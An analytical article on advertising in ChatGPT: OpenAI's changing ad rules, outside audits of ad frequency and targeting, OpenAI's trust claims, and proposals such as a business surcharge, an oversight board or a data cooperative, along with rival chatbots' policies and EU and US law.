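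The same version lists conversations that should carry no ads, including those about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and those that show grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. These are much the same weaknesses that Hitzig fears advertising could exploit. OpenAI called the November text a clarification of existing rules, so it is unclear whether any of these protections are new.

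#### SE Ranking's 50,006 prompts

A large test found ChatGPT ads on healthcare prompts, which at first seems to show that the ban has failed. Deda's employer, SE Ranking, sells tools to marketers. On 23 July it sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts from the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas, and recorded any ads. Ads appeared on 25.94% of all the prompts and on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, or roughly 700. The company had found ads on only 2.64% of healthcare prompts in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

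Deda also used embeddings to check whether the ads matched the prompts. Of all the ads, 14.35% were no closer to their own prompt than to a random one. In healthcare the figure was only 5%, so most of those ads were relevant to their prompts. Such ads would clearly breach the February wording, which named health, but whether they breach the October wording depends on what the prompts were.

Under OpenAI's current rules, a chat in which someone asks for the "best blood pressure monitor under $60" can carry an ad. A chat should not carry one if the user writes that their reading was 170 over 105 this morning, that their mother died of a stroke and that they need a monitor today. Both users want the same product, but the second has also disclosed a health condition.

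SE Ranking used only commercial prompts, and its report does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the second kind. Search Engine Journal drew the same distinction and concluded that the 28.69% figure is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed. Still, ads now appear regularly beside questions about healthcare, which a reader of the February post would not have expected.

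The 28.76% figure for news and politics is even less alarming than it looks. Many of those prompts asked about newspaper subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct mail company. More than half the ads in that category did not fit the prompt. For example, someone who wanted to subscribe to a New Jersey newspaper saw an ad for a Texas electricity supplier.

SE Ranking sells a service that tracks ads in ChatGPT and AI Mode, and promotes it in its report, so it would benefit if marketers thought these ads were common and worth watching. But it also reported that its own ads in ChatGPT received 1,263 clicks from about 97,000 views and brought in so few sign-ups that it stopped the campaign.

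The comparison with Google also needs care, because SE Ranking chose search terms that triggered text ads in Google and collected the two sets of results 23 days apart. The choice of terms should, if anything, have raised Google's rate, so it does not explain why Google showed so few healthcare ads, though Google may be stricter about them.

#### What a direct test would need

To test the ban itself, researchers would have to send ChatGPT messages that clearly disclose an illness, a bereavement or a debt, and count the ads. They would need a lot of messages. Suppose OpenAI's system misses one sensitive chat in a hundred, and that a missed chat then shows an ad as often as SE Ranking's healthcare prompts did. Only about 3 sensitive chats in 1,000 would carry an ad:

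0.01 × 0.2869 ≈ 0.0029

The researchers would have to send about 1,040 messages for a 95% chance of seeing even one ad. Seeing no ads in a few dozen messages would therefore be weak evidence that the ban works. A single ad beside a message about cancer would show that the ban can fail, but not how often it does.

#### Health and finance advertisers

OpenAI has separate rules about who may advertise, and it approves health and finance advertisers in the United States case by case. The eligible health categories include medical tests, health insurance and consumer medical devices, so the company in the earlier example that sells a $150 heart monitor could now apply. The eligible finance categories include credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. OpenAI bars ads for debt settlement and credit repair, but does not specify on its page whether payday loans count as personal loans.

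These categories have changed quickly. On 10 August the rules still banned ads for legal advice. Before the end of the month OpenAI allowed licensed professionals in the United States to run them, including ads about immigration and personal injury.

Like the February rules, the November rules do not limit which past chats OpenAI may use to help choose an ad, and the new categories make that gap more important. With personalisation on, a man who told ChatGPT in March that he could not pay his rent could see an ad for a personal loan when he asks in April which bank has the lowest rates.

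### An audit with simulated accounts

The most detailed outside study of the ads is a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated accounts to see how a platform treats different kinds of user. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published it on 5 August as *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. Three of them, including Friedler, also wrote the October article on who sees ads in ChatGPT.

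The team created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is about one ad for every 35 conversations. SE Ranking's rate was roughly nine times as high, probably because all its prompts were commercial.

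The ads mostly promoted companies rather than specific products, and retailers and information businesses accounted for about 57% of them. They were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. This supports Hitzig's prediction that the first ads would follow the rules, at least those that someone can check by looking at the screen.

The audit also found that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. The odds ratio was 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 3% chance of seeing an ad gives odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.031. An odds ratio of 0.98 means that each extra $1,000 reduces those odds by 2%:

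new odds = old odds × 0.98^(extra income in thousands of dollars)

The 2% reduction in odds compounds with each additional $1,000 of median income. If an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 has ads in 30 of every 1,000 conversations, an account from a $60,000 neighbourhood would have them in about 25, because the odds are multiplied by 0.98 ten times. At $100,000, the figure would be about 11. Because 0.98 is rounded, that last figure could be from about 9 to 14, and the calculation assumes that the same ratio applies across the whole income range.

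The study cannot explain the difference. ChatGPT may have shown more ads because the simulated conversations differed, because advertisers targeted certain places, or because its system predicted that some users would be more valuable to advertisers. The result does not prove that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. The researchers found no statistically significant link between ads and race, but they said their sample was too small to rule one out.

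Simulated accounts do not buy anything, so the audit cannot show whether the ads persuaded or harmed anyone. It also cannot show whether an intimate detail from an old chat influenced which ad appeared. The gap between rich and poor could be wider among real users, because richer people can more easily afford a plan without ads.

An advertiser could influence an answer even if its ad is kept separate. Deda reports that, when an ad appeared, the answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. This is weak evidence against obvious steering by OpenAI, which would probably have produced higher figures. A better test would compare how often ChatGPT mentions a brand in answers to the same question before and after the company starts advertising. It would be a warning sign if mentions of a mattress company rose from 4% of answers to 9% while those of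 rivals that did not advertise stayed level.

### OpenAI's evidence on trust

OpenAI says ads have not damaged people's trust in ChatGPT. On 26 March, just over six weeks into the test, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low ad dismissal rates and steady improvements in ad relevance. It cited these results as a reason to expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 31 August, OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" during the global expansion.

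The August statement is weaker than the March one. "No impact" implies a comparison, presumably with people who saw no ads or with the period before the launch. "Remained strong" could be true even if trust fell. If 80% of users trusted ChatGPT in February and 76% did in August, many companies would call both figures strong.

OpenAI gave no figures with either statement, so outsiders do not know what it asked people, how many answered or how large a drop it could have detected. A comparison limited to current users would also miss anyone who had left because of the ads. And an average could hide a loss of trust among the people who confide most, who may be a small share of users.

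A low dismissal rate is hard to interpret even when the exact figure is known. To hide an ad, a user has to open a menu and select an option, which neither people who like the ad nor people who ignore it will do. The logged-out user who spoke to AdExchanger said the ads had not reduced her trust, because OpenAI marked them clearly. She also doubted she would have noticed them if she had not read about them in the news.

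Trust in ChatGPT may also depend on what people know about how it selects ads. Someone who assumes an ad is based only on the current chat might answer a survey differently after learning that past chats helped select it. OpenAI has published no test of this.

### Which rules have held

| Rule | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ads stay outside the answer, with a label | Held | The audit and SE Ranking both found ads separate from answers |
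| Plus and more expensive plans have no ads | Held | OpenAI repeated the rule in October, and no known case contradicts it |
| Free users can refuse ads | Held, but apparently at a higher price | Users who refuse ads now lose some tools as well as messages |
| Only logged-in adults see ads | Dropped | Logged-out users have seen ads since April |
| No ads near sensitive or regulated topics | Narrowed | OpenAI now protects personal disclosures but not whole subjects such as health |
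| The most relevant ad comes first | Dropped | Bids now count too |
| Ads do not influence what ChatGPT says | Outsiders cannot fully check | They can compare answers but cannot inspect how OpenAI trains the model |
| Advertisers receive no conversations | Outsiders cannot fully check | There is no known breach, but Facebook's leak of user IDs lasted at least 20 months |
| No optimising for time spent, and trust ahead of revenue | Outsiders cannot check | The evidence is in OpenAI's internal measurements and decisions |

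The rules that OpenAI dropped or narrowed had all limited how many ads it could sell or how much bids could count. A digital advertising executive told AdExchanger that many advertisers could not spend their budgets in April because ChatGPT was not showing enough ads. Including logged-out users and allowing ads near medical advice both let ChatGPT show more. Hitzig predicted this kind of pressure, and it came much sooner than her comparison with Facebook might suggest. But the timing does not prove that OpenAI changed the rules for money. It had planned from the start to include logged-out users, and it may have found that its original ban blocked a lot of harmless ads.

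OpenAI has not taken the steps that would most strongly support Hitzig's case. Its rule against ads inside answers, probably the rule that costs it the most revenue, has held in every outside test so far. OpenAI is also not known to have switched personalisation back on for people who had turned it off. Its principles are now almost eleven months old, whereas Facebook overrode its users' privacy settings less than ten months after promising them a vote.

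## Paying for free access without exploiting conversations

Hitzig accepts advertising because chatbots are expensive to run, and without some other source of money the most powerful tools would go only to people who can afford them. In the essay that DT Next reprinted, she proposed three ways to keep access wide without letting companies exploit people's fears.

### What ChatGPT costs

These were the US prices on 10 October 2026, according to CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* (2026). OpenAI's help pages describe what each plan includes.

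| Plan | Monthly price | Ads | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Unlimited everyday text chats |
| Free, refusing ads | $0 | No | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools, such as image generation |
| Go | $8 | Yes | Unlimited everyday text chats and higher limits on some other features |
| Plus | $20 | No | More models and higher limits |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | No | Pro models and much more use; the $500 plan adds the fastest versions of two leading models |

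Only people on the Free plan can give up features to avoid ads. According to OpenAI, Go subscribers who want to avoid ads must upgrade to Plus or return to Free.

Hitzig cited subscriptions of up to $250 a month. The top price has since doubled to $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, for a plan described in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

### The case for ads as a way to widen access

Someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would need nearly three days' income to pay for a month of ChatGPT Go, and might not have a bank card. Advertising removes both obstacles without requiring anyone to prove they are poor. It also gives a company some reason to be generous to free users, because their extra questions can bring in money instead of only adding to the computing bill.

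Some evidence suggests that free access has improved. In January, OpenAI advertised Go as offering ten times as many messages as the Free plan. It now says both plans include unlimited everyday text chats. That fits its promise that ads would let people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. But cheaper models or competition from Gemini could have led to the same change, and OpenAI has not published how much of its ad income it spends on free users.

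Ads cannot be paying for most of the service yet. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cited an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $9 billion on computing power in 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads. OpenAI's costs have grown since, while ads bring in at most about $3 per weekly user a year. Investors and paying customers still cover much of the rest. Hitzig also mentions poorer people's access to the strongest models, which the ad money does little to provide.

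Because ads bring in so little per user, OpenAI could replace that income with a small fee for an ad-free plan, which it does not sell. Matching the average ad income would take about 25 cents a month, compared with $20 a month for Plus. The actual fee would need to be higher, because the people most willing to pay are probably worth more to advertisers and small payments are expensive to process, but even ten times the average would be $2.50 a month. People who could not pay would still see the ads, so the plan would mainly help those who need help least.

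### A surcharge on business customers

Hitzig first proposes an explicit cross-subsidy, in which one group of customers pays for another's service. Businesses that use AI for valuable work that employees once did would pay extra, and the money would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. Her example is a property website that uses AI to write listings or valuation reports.

Hitzig's main precedent is the US system for keeping phone and broadband service affordable. The Federal Communications Commission requires telecom companies to pay a share of certain revenues into the Universal Service Fund, and most pass the cost on to customers. Part of the money goes to Lifeline, which takes up to $9.25 a month off the bills of most participating low-income households. Hitzig also cites charges on electricity bills that fund help for poorer customers.

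The phone fund has lasted for decades, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld how it raises money. But its rate rose from under 6% in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025, largely because customers moved from phone services that pay into the fund to internet services that do not. Its administrators have also struggled to check who qualifies. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could not confirm eligibility for about 36% of the Lifeline recipients it reviewed.

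#### How large the surcharge would be

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue months earlier than planned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). On 4 November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said businesses brought in more than half of total revenue, as 吕 reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

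OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualized business revenue was therefore at least $25 billion. Annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

surcharge = ad revenue ÷ business revenue

This gives 8% (2 ÷ 25) for the lower figure and 12% (3 ÷ 25) for the higher one. Both are slight overestimates, because businesses account for more than half of revenue. A company that pays $25 a month per employee for ChatGPT Business would pay $2 to $3 more per employee each month.

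That assumes no customer leaves or cuts back. A more careful version is:

net gain = B × [s × (1 − e × s) − m × e × s]

B is business revenue, s is the surcharge, and e is the percentage by which use falls for each 1% rise in price. The last term subtracts the profit on lost sales, where m is the share of each dollar of those sales that OpenAI would have kept after paying for computing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows e or m, so the table below uses invented values of e and sets m at 0.5.

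| Fall in use for each 1% rise in price | Surcharge to replace $2 billion | Surcharge to replace $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12% |
| 0.5% | About 12% | About 18% |
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, a surcharge could add at most about $1.6 billion, at a rate of 25%. If OpenAI raised the rate further, it would lose more from departing customers than it gained from the rest. Whether the idea works for one company acting alone therefore depends on how easily its customers can leave.

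Business customers seem to be watching prices closely. Friar told shareholders that they had begun to focus on "cost per unit of intelligence", and OpenAI has been cutting prices. A company that dislikes the surcharge could switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own servers. Brockman told the same meeting that people are wrong to think open-source models are cheaper, but a surcharge would narrow any price advantage OpenAI's models have over them.

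#### Who would collect it and who would get it

OpenAI sets its own prices, so it could introduce a surcharge immediately, but it has little reason to while its ad business is growing and rivals charge nothing extra. Customers couldn't avoid an industry-wide levy by switching between the companies it covers, but in the United States such a levy would take an act of Congress, as the phone fund did. Even then, if a business downloaded an open-weight model, there might be no seller to collect the levy from. If many customers moved to options outside the levy, its rate could climb high, as the phone fund's did.

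Hitzig would charge only for work that people used to do. This makes the levy fairer in one way but much harder to run, because a new property website, for example, may never have employed anyone to write its listings. If only a third of OpenAI's business revenue qualified, the simple rates would triple to 24% and 36%. A small charge on all business use would be easier to run, but hospitals and charities would also have to pay it.

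Using the money to pay AI companies for each active free user would give them another reason to chase daily users, which Hitzig wants to avoid. Vouchers for people on low incomes would create less of this incentive, but they would reach far fewer people. At $96 a year each, $3 billion would buy ChatGPT Go for about 31 million people, while ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

A surcharge by itself also would not stop OpenAI from selling ads. ChatGPT Go subscribers already pay and still see them. The surcharge would need to come with a binding promise about advertising, or OpenAI could collect both the surcharge and ad revenue.

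### An oversight board with binding powers

Hitzig would also accept advertising if a board with real authority supervised it. The board would include independent experts and representatives of the people whose data is at stake. It would decide what conversational data OpenAI could use for targeted ads, what counts as a material policy change and what users are told.

In April 2026, OpenAI narrowed its ban on ads near sensitive topics without correcting its February post. Under Hitzig's scheme, such a board could have ruled that this was a material change and required OpenAI to tell users, even if it then approved the new rule.

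#### Workers on German boards

Hitzig cites a German system to show that a law can force private companies to share formal power. Companies with more than 2,000 employees in the country must give workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders usually keep control because the chair they choose can break a tie.

The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied worker representation on company boards using a 1994 reform. Stock corporations founded before the reform had to give workers a third of the board seats, while otherwise similar ones founded afterwards did not. Their 2021 paper found that worker seats had little effect on wages and did not reduce profits, while investment in buildings and machinery rose. These results should reassure companies that fear such boards, but they are less encouraging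 for people who expect the boards to change much.

Volkswagen, one of Hitzig's examples, shows that a board with worker representatives can miss cheating. Workers held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could cheat emissions tests. The scheme came to light after outside researchers measured exhaust on the road and US regulators followed up. Researchers cannot measure OpenAI's ad auction from outside in a comparable way, so a board there would need access to the software itself.

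#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, comes closer to what Hitzig has in mind. Meta funds it through a separate trust and has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. But Meta does not have to follow the board's broader policy recommendations, and the board has no authority over the data Meta uses for advertising. In 2022 the board published about a dozen decisions, while users sent it about 1.3 million appeals.

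In 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed the scale of "cross-check", a programme that gave millions of prominent users special treatment when they broke the rules. The board then said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with the board about it. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them.

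Hitzig acknowledges that critics have questioned how effective the board is. Her version would be stronger because it could make binding decisions on policy as well as on single cases. This power would help only if the board's members could find out what the ad system does.

#### What the board would have to see

Qiu and Mei set out three practical requirements for trustworthy commercial influence: it must be possible to tell that an intervention happened, to estimate what the person would have done without it, and to contest or reverse it. To apply these requirements to ads in ChatGPT, the board would need records of which past chats affected which auctions, the power to order experiments that randomly withhold ads, and engineers who report to it rather than to OpenAI.

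Monthly summaries from the company would not be enough, because a small increase in the weight given to old chats would show up only as higher revenue per ad.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights made overlapping suggestions before the ads began: regular independent audits, strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model, and a ban on paid influence over answers. A regulator could impose these without creating a board, but users would then lose the representation that seats on a board would give them.

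Choosing representatives for a billion users would be difficult. Employees can vote at work and often have unions, but fewer than 1% of Facebook's users voted on its policies. The board could instead draw ordinary users at random, as courts do with jurors, and pay them to spend several weeks studying the evidence. These users would probably represent the public better than the small group that turns out for an online vote.

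A board would cost much less than a surcharge, so it would give customers little reason to leave. Getting OpenAI to accept one would be harder. No US law requires board seats for workers, let alone users, and Elizabeth Warren's 2018 bill to give employees 40% of the board seats at large companies did not pass. A legal settlement is more realistic. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC required it to create an independent privacy committee on its board of directors, though this is less than Hitzig asks for.

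### A trust or cooperative for the conversation archive

Under Hitzig's third proposal, an independent body with a legal duty to users would control their data. Her example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that stores encrypted health records for its members. Each member chooses which research projects may use their records. Members also set the cooperative's policies at a general assembly and elect an ethics board, which vets researchers' requests.

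MIDATA dates from 2015 and has supported research, including an app in which people with pollen allergies recorded their symptoms. It shows that people will contribute sensitive data on these terms. But the allergy project attracted only thousands of users, and MIDATA did not have to persuade a large company to give up control of data the company was already making money from.

#### Why live chats are harder than health records

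A researcher who wants health records can wait weeks for an ethics board to decide, but an advertising system has to choose an ad before the user stops reading the answer. If one in a thousand of the 2.6 billion daily messages counted in July 2025 led to a request for permission, members would face 2.6 million requests a day.

Members could give standing instructions instead, such as "use my shopping history but nothing about my health or my marriage", and the cooperative could set a cautious default for members who gave none. OpenAI's ad system would have to check these permissions before it accessed the archive. Someone would still have to decide how to classify a chat that covers both a mattress purchase and the member's marriage.

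The cooperative could not keep the chats away from OpenAI, because ChatGPT has to process the current message to answer it and needs saved memories if the user wants answers that take them into account. MIDATA controls outsiders' access to data, whereas OpenAI needs the data to provide the service and also wants to use it for ads. The cooperative would therefore govern the advertising use of data that OpenAI already holds, and it would need the same inspection powers as the oversight board.

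#### What the ad system needs to know

Hitzig's research offers a way to write the rules. In *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, presented in 2022, she and Andreas Haupt asked how much a system has to learn about people to reach a decision. They define a privacy violation as the system learning something about a person that it did not need to determine the outcome.

In a second-price auction with sealed bids, for instance, the auctioneer sees the winner's exact bid, although knowing it was the highest would be enough. If the auctioneer instead raises the price until only one bidder remains, the winner never has to reveal the most they would have paid. Both auctions can end with the same buyer and the same price.

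Under the same test, using the mattress shopper's separation to find her a cooling queen mattress under $800 would be a violation, because OpenAI does not need to know about it for that purpose. But if the aim is to find the ad she is most likely to click, information about her separation may be necessary, and the definition would allow its use. The test does not determine which aim to choose. The cooperative's members would decide that, and their choice would matter more than any decision about a single chat.

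#### Getting OpenAI to take part

European law gives people the right to a copy of their data in a form they can take elsewhere, and the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 sets rules for data cooperatives. But OpenAI keeps its own copy unless the user has it deleted, and it doesn't have to let a cooperative decide how its ad system uses that copy.

A cooperative could start without OpenAI's consent by asking members to turn personalisation off together until the company agreed to terms, but this would cost OpenAI little. If the archive raises ad income by a fifth, as in the invented auction, it would account for 50 cents of the $3 that an average user brings in each year. Ten million members could therefore withhold $5 million a year, compared with OpenAI's total annual revenue of about $50 billion. The threat would be more serious if members were also ready to move to another chatbot and take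 their history with them.

### Chatbots that refuse ads

Anthropic has chosen the simplest alternative, keeping ads out of Claude. According to Qiu and Mei, by May 2026 it had promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude would not include unrequested product placements. Hitzig, who now works for Anthropic, was unenthusiastic about this option in February, pointing out that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy.

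Axios called ads in chats a key sticking point among AI companies that month, and Anthropic's commercials had made the dispute public. In one, a man asks a "chatbot" for help talking to his mother, and it promotes a dating site. OpenAI's rules forbid this kind of sponsored steering, so Altman had a point when he called the campaign dishonest. The commercials more closely resembled what chatbots proved able to do in the book and flight experiments than anything OpenAI had announced.

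The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicted that the cost of servers and chips would probably push every AI company into advertising. Qiu and Mei's survey of official statements from May found more mixed results.

| Service | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | No ads |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole session |
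| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the AI summary, and inside it in some countries |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placements in chats, but Meta may use the chats to personalise ads in its other apps |
| Perplexity | Users can shop, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |

"No ads in the chat" is too weak a test. Someone could confide in Meta AI, see no ads there, and later get a related ad on Instagram. Anthropic's promise, as Qiu and Mei summarise it, concerns what appears in Claude. A complete promise would also rule out using conversations to choose ads anywhere else.

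Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so it already uses a voluntary form of Hitzig's cross-subsidy. OpenAI has become more like Anthropic since February, because businesses are now its largest source of revenue. That weakens the argument that OpenAI must sell ads, though it has many more free users to support. Anthropic's promise has the same flaw as OpenAI's principles, because the company that wrote it could change it.

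### Ads that ignore past chats

A company could also show ads without using people's past chats to choose them. The argument that ads pay for free access supports this compromise quite well. Ads bring in money however they are chosen, so the argument favours using past chats only for the extra income from personalisation.

Studies of ordinary websites disagree about how much tracking adds to ad income. In 2019 Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a website earned only about 4% more from an ad when it could use a tracking cookie. In the same year Google, which had an interest in the result, reported that turning such cookies off in a randomised experiment cut large publishers' ad income by 52% on average.

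If these figures carried over to ChatGPT, giving up personalisation would cost about $0.1 billion to $1.6 billion of a $3 billion run rate. A business surcharge of roughly 0.5% to 6% would make up the loss if no customers left. The lower end seems more plausible to the extent that a chat reveals more about what someone wants to buy than an ordinary web page. OpenAI already runs contextual ads in Europe, so it could measure the difference precisely.

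The default matters too. In the United States, OpenAI personalises ads until the user objects. Help Net Security describes a gentler default, in which ads are initially based on the current chat, rough location and device, and OpenAI asks before personalising them. People often refuse when a company asks plainly. After Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission for tracking in 2021, Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

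Contextual ads could still draw on a divorce that someone mentions in the same chat, but it would not affect the ads they see in every later chat.

### What the law already forbids

#### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bans the use of sensitive data unless the person gives explicit consent or a specific exception applies. Three rulings by the EU's highest court make this ban especially awkward for anyone who wants to base ads on a conversation archive.

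- In August 2022 it held that the rule also covers information that reveals something sensitive indirectly. A series of messages that points to Parkinson's disease could qualify, even if the person never names an illness.
- In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rule applies to all of it. It also rejected Meta's main arguments for personalising ads without consent.
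- In October 2024 it held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for advertising without limits on time or type.

OpenAI could still ask Europeans for explicit consent. Under these rulings, it would probably also have to limit how old the data used for ads could be, and consent to "more relevant ads" might not be specific enough to cover using information about someone's depression.

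Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, a list that does not include grief. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Targeting someone in debt with a payday loan might meet that standard, but selling a $150 heart monitor to a frightened man probably would not.

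#### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The main federal health privacy rules cover doctors, hospitals and insurers, but normally don't cover what a person tells ChatGPT about a lump. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can partly enforce a company's own promises. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle charges that it had shared users' health information with Facebook and others for advertising after promising to keep it private. The FTC would have a harder case against OpenAI, because OpenAI does its targeting in-house and tells users about it.

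Many state privacy laws let people refuse targeted advertising, but they typically define it as advertising based on what someone does on other companies' websites and apps. Ads that OpenAI targets using conversations in its own product can fall outside that definition. The same laws often require consent before a company processes sensitive data, and that requirement may protect users more. Washington State's My Health My Data Act is stricter than most. It covers inferences about a person's health, requires consent for uses beyond the service the person asked for, and allows individuals to sue.

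Officials have also begun asking about chatbot advertising. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion-style chatbots make money from engagement and how they use information from conversations. In January 2026 Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI and several competitors about their plans for ads. Neither step created a rule, and there still appears to be no federal law specifically on chatbot ads. The NYU Stern Center pointed to a California law on labelling AI-generated content as a starting point, but a label doesn't explain why a particular person saw that content.

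Utah has gone furthest, with a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. Suppliers of these chatbots may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to promote or how to present it, except when they advertise the chatbot itself. This is very close to a ban on what Hitzig fears, but it covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would think can do so. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, so OpenAI could probably still use a Utah user's remark about a separation to sell them a mattress.
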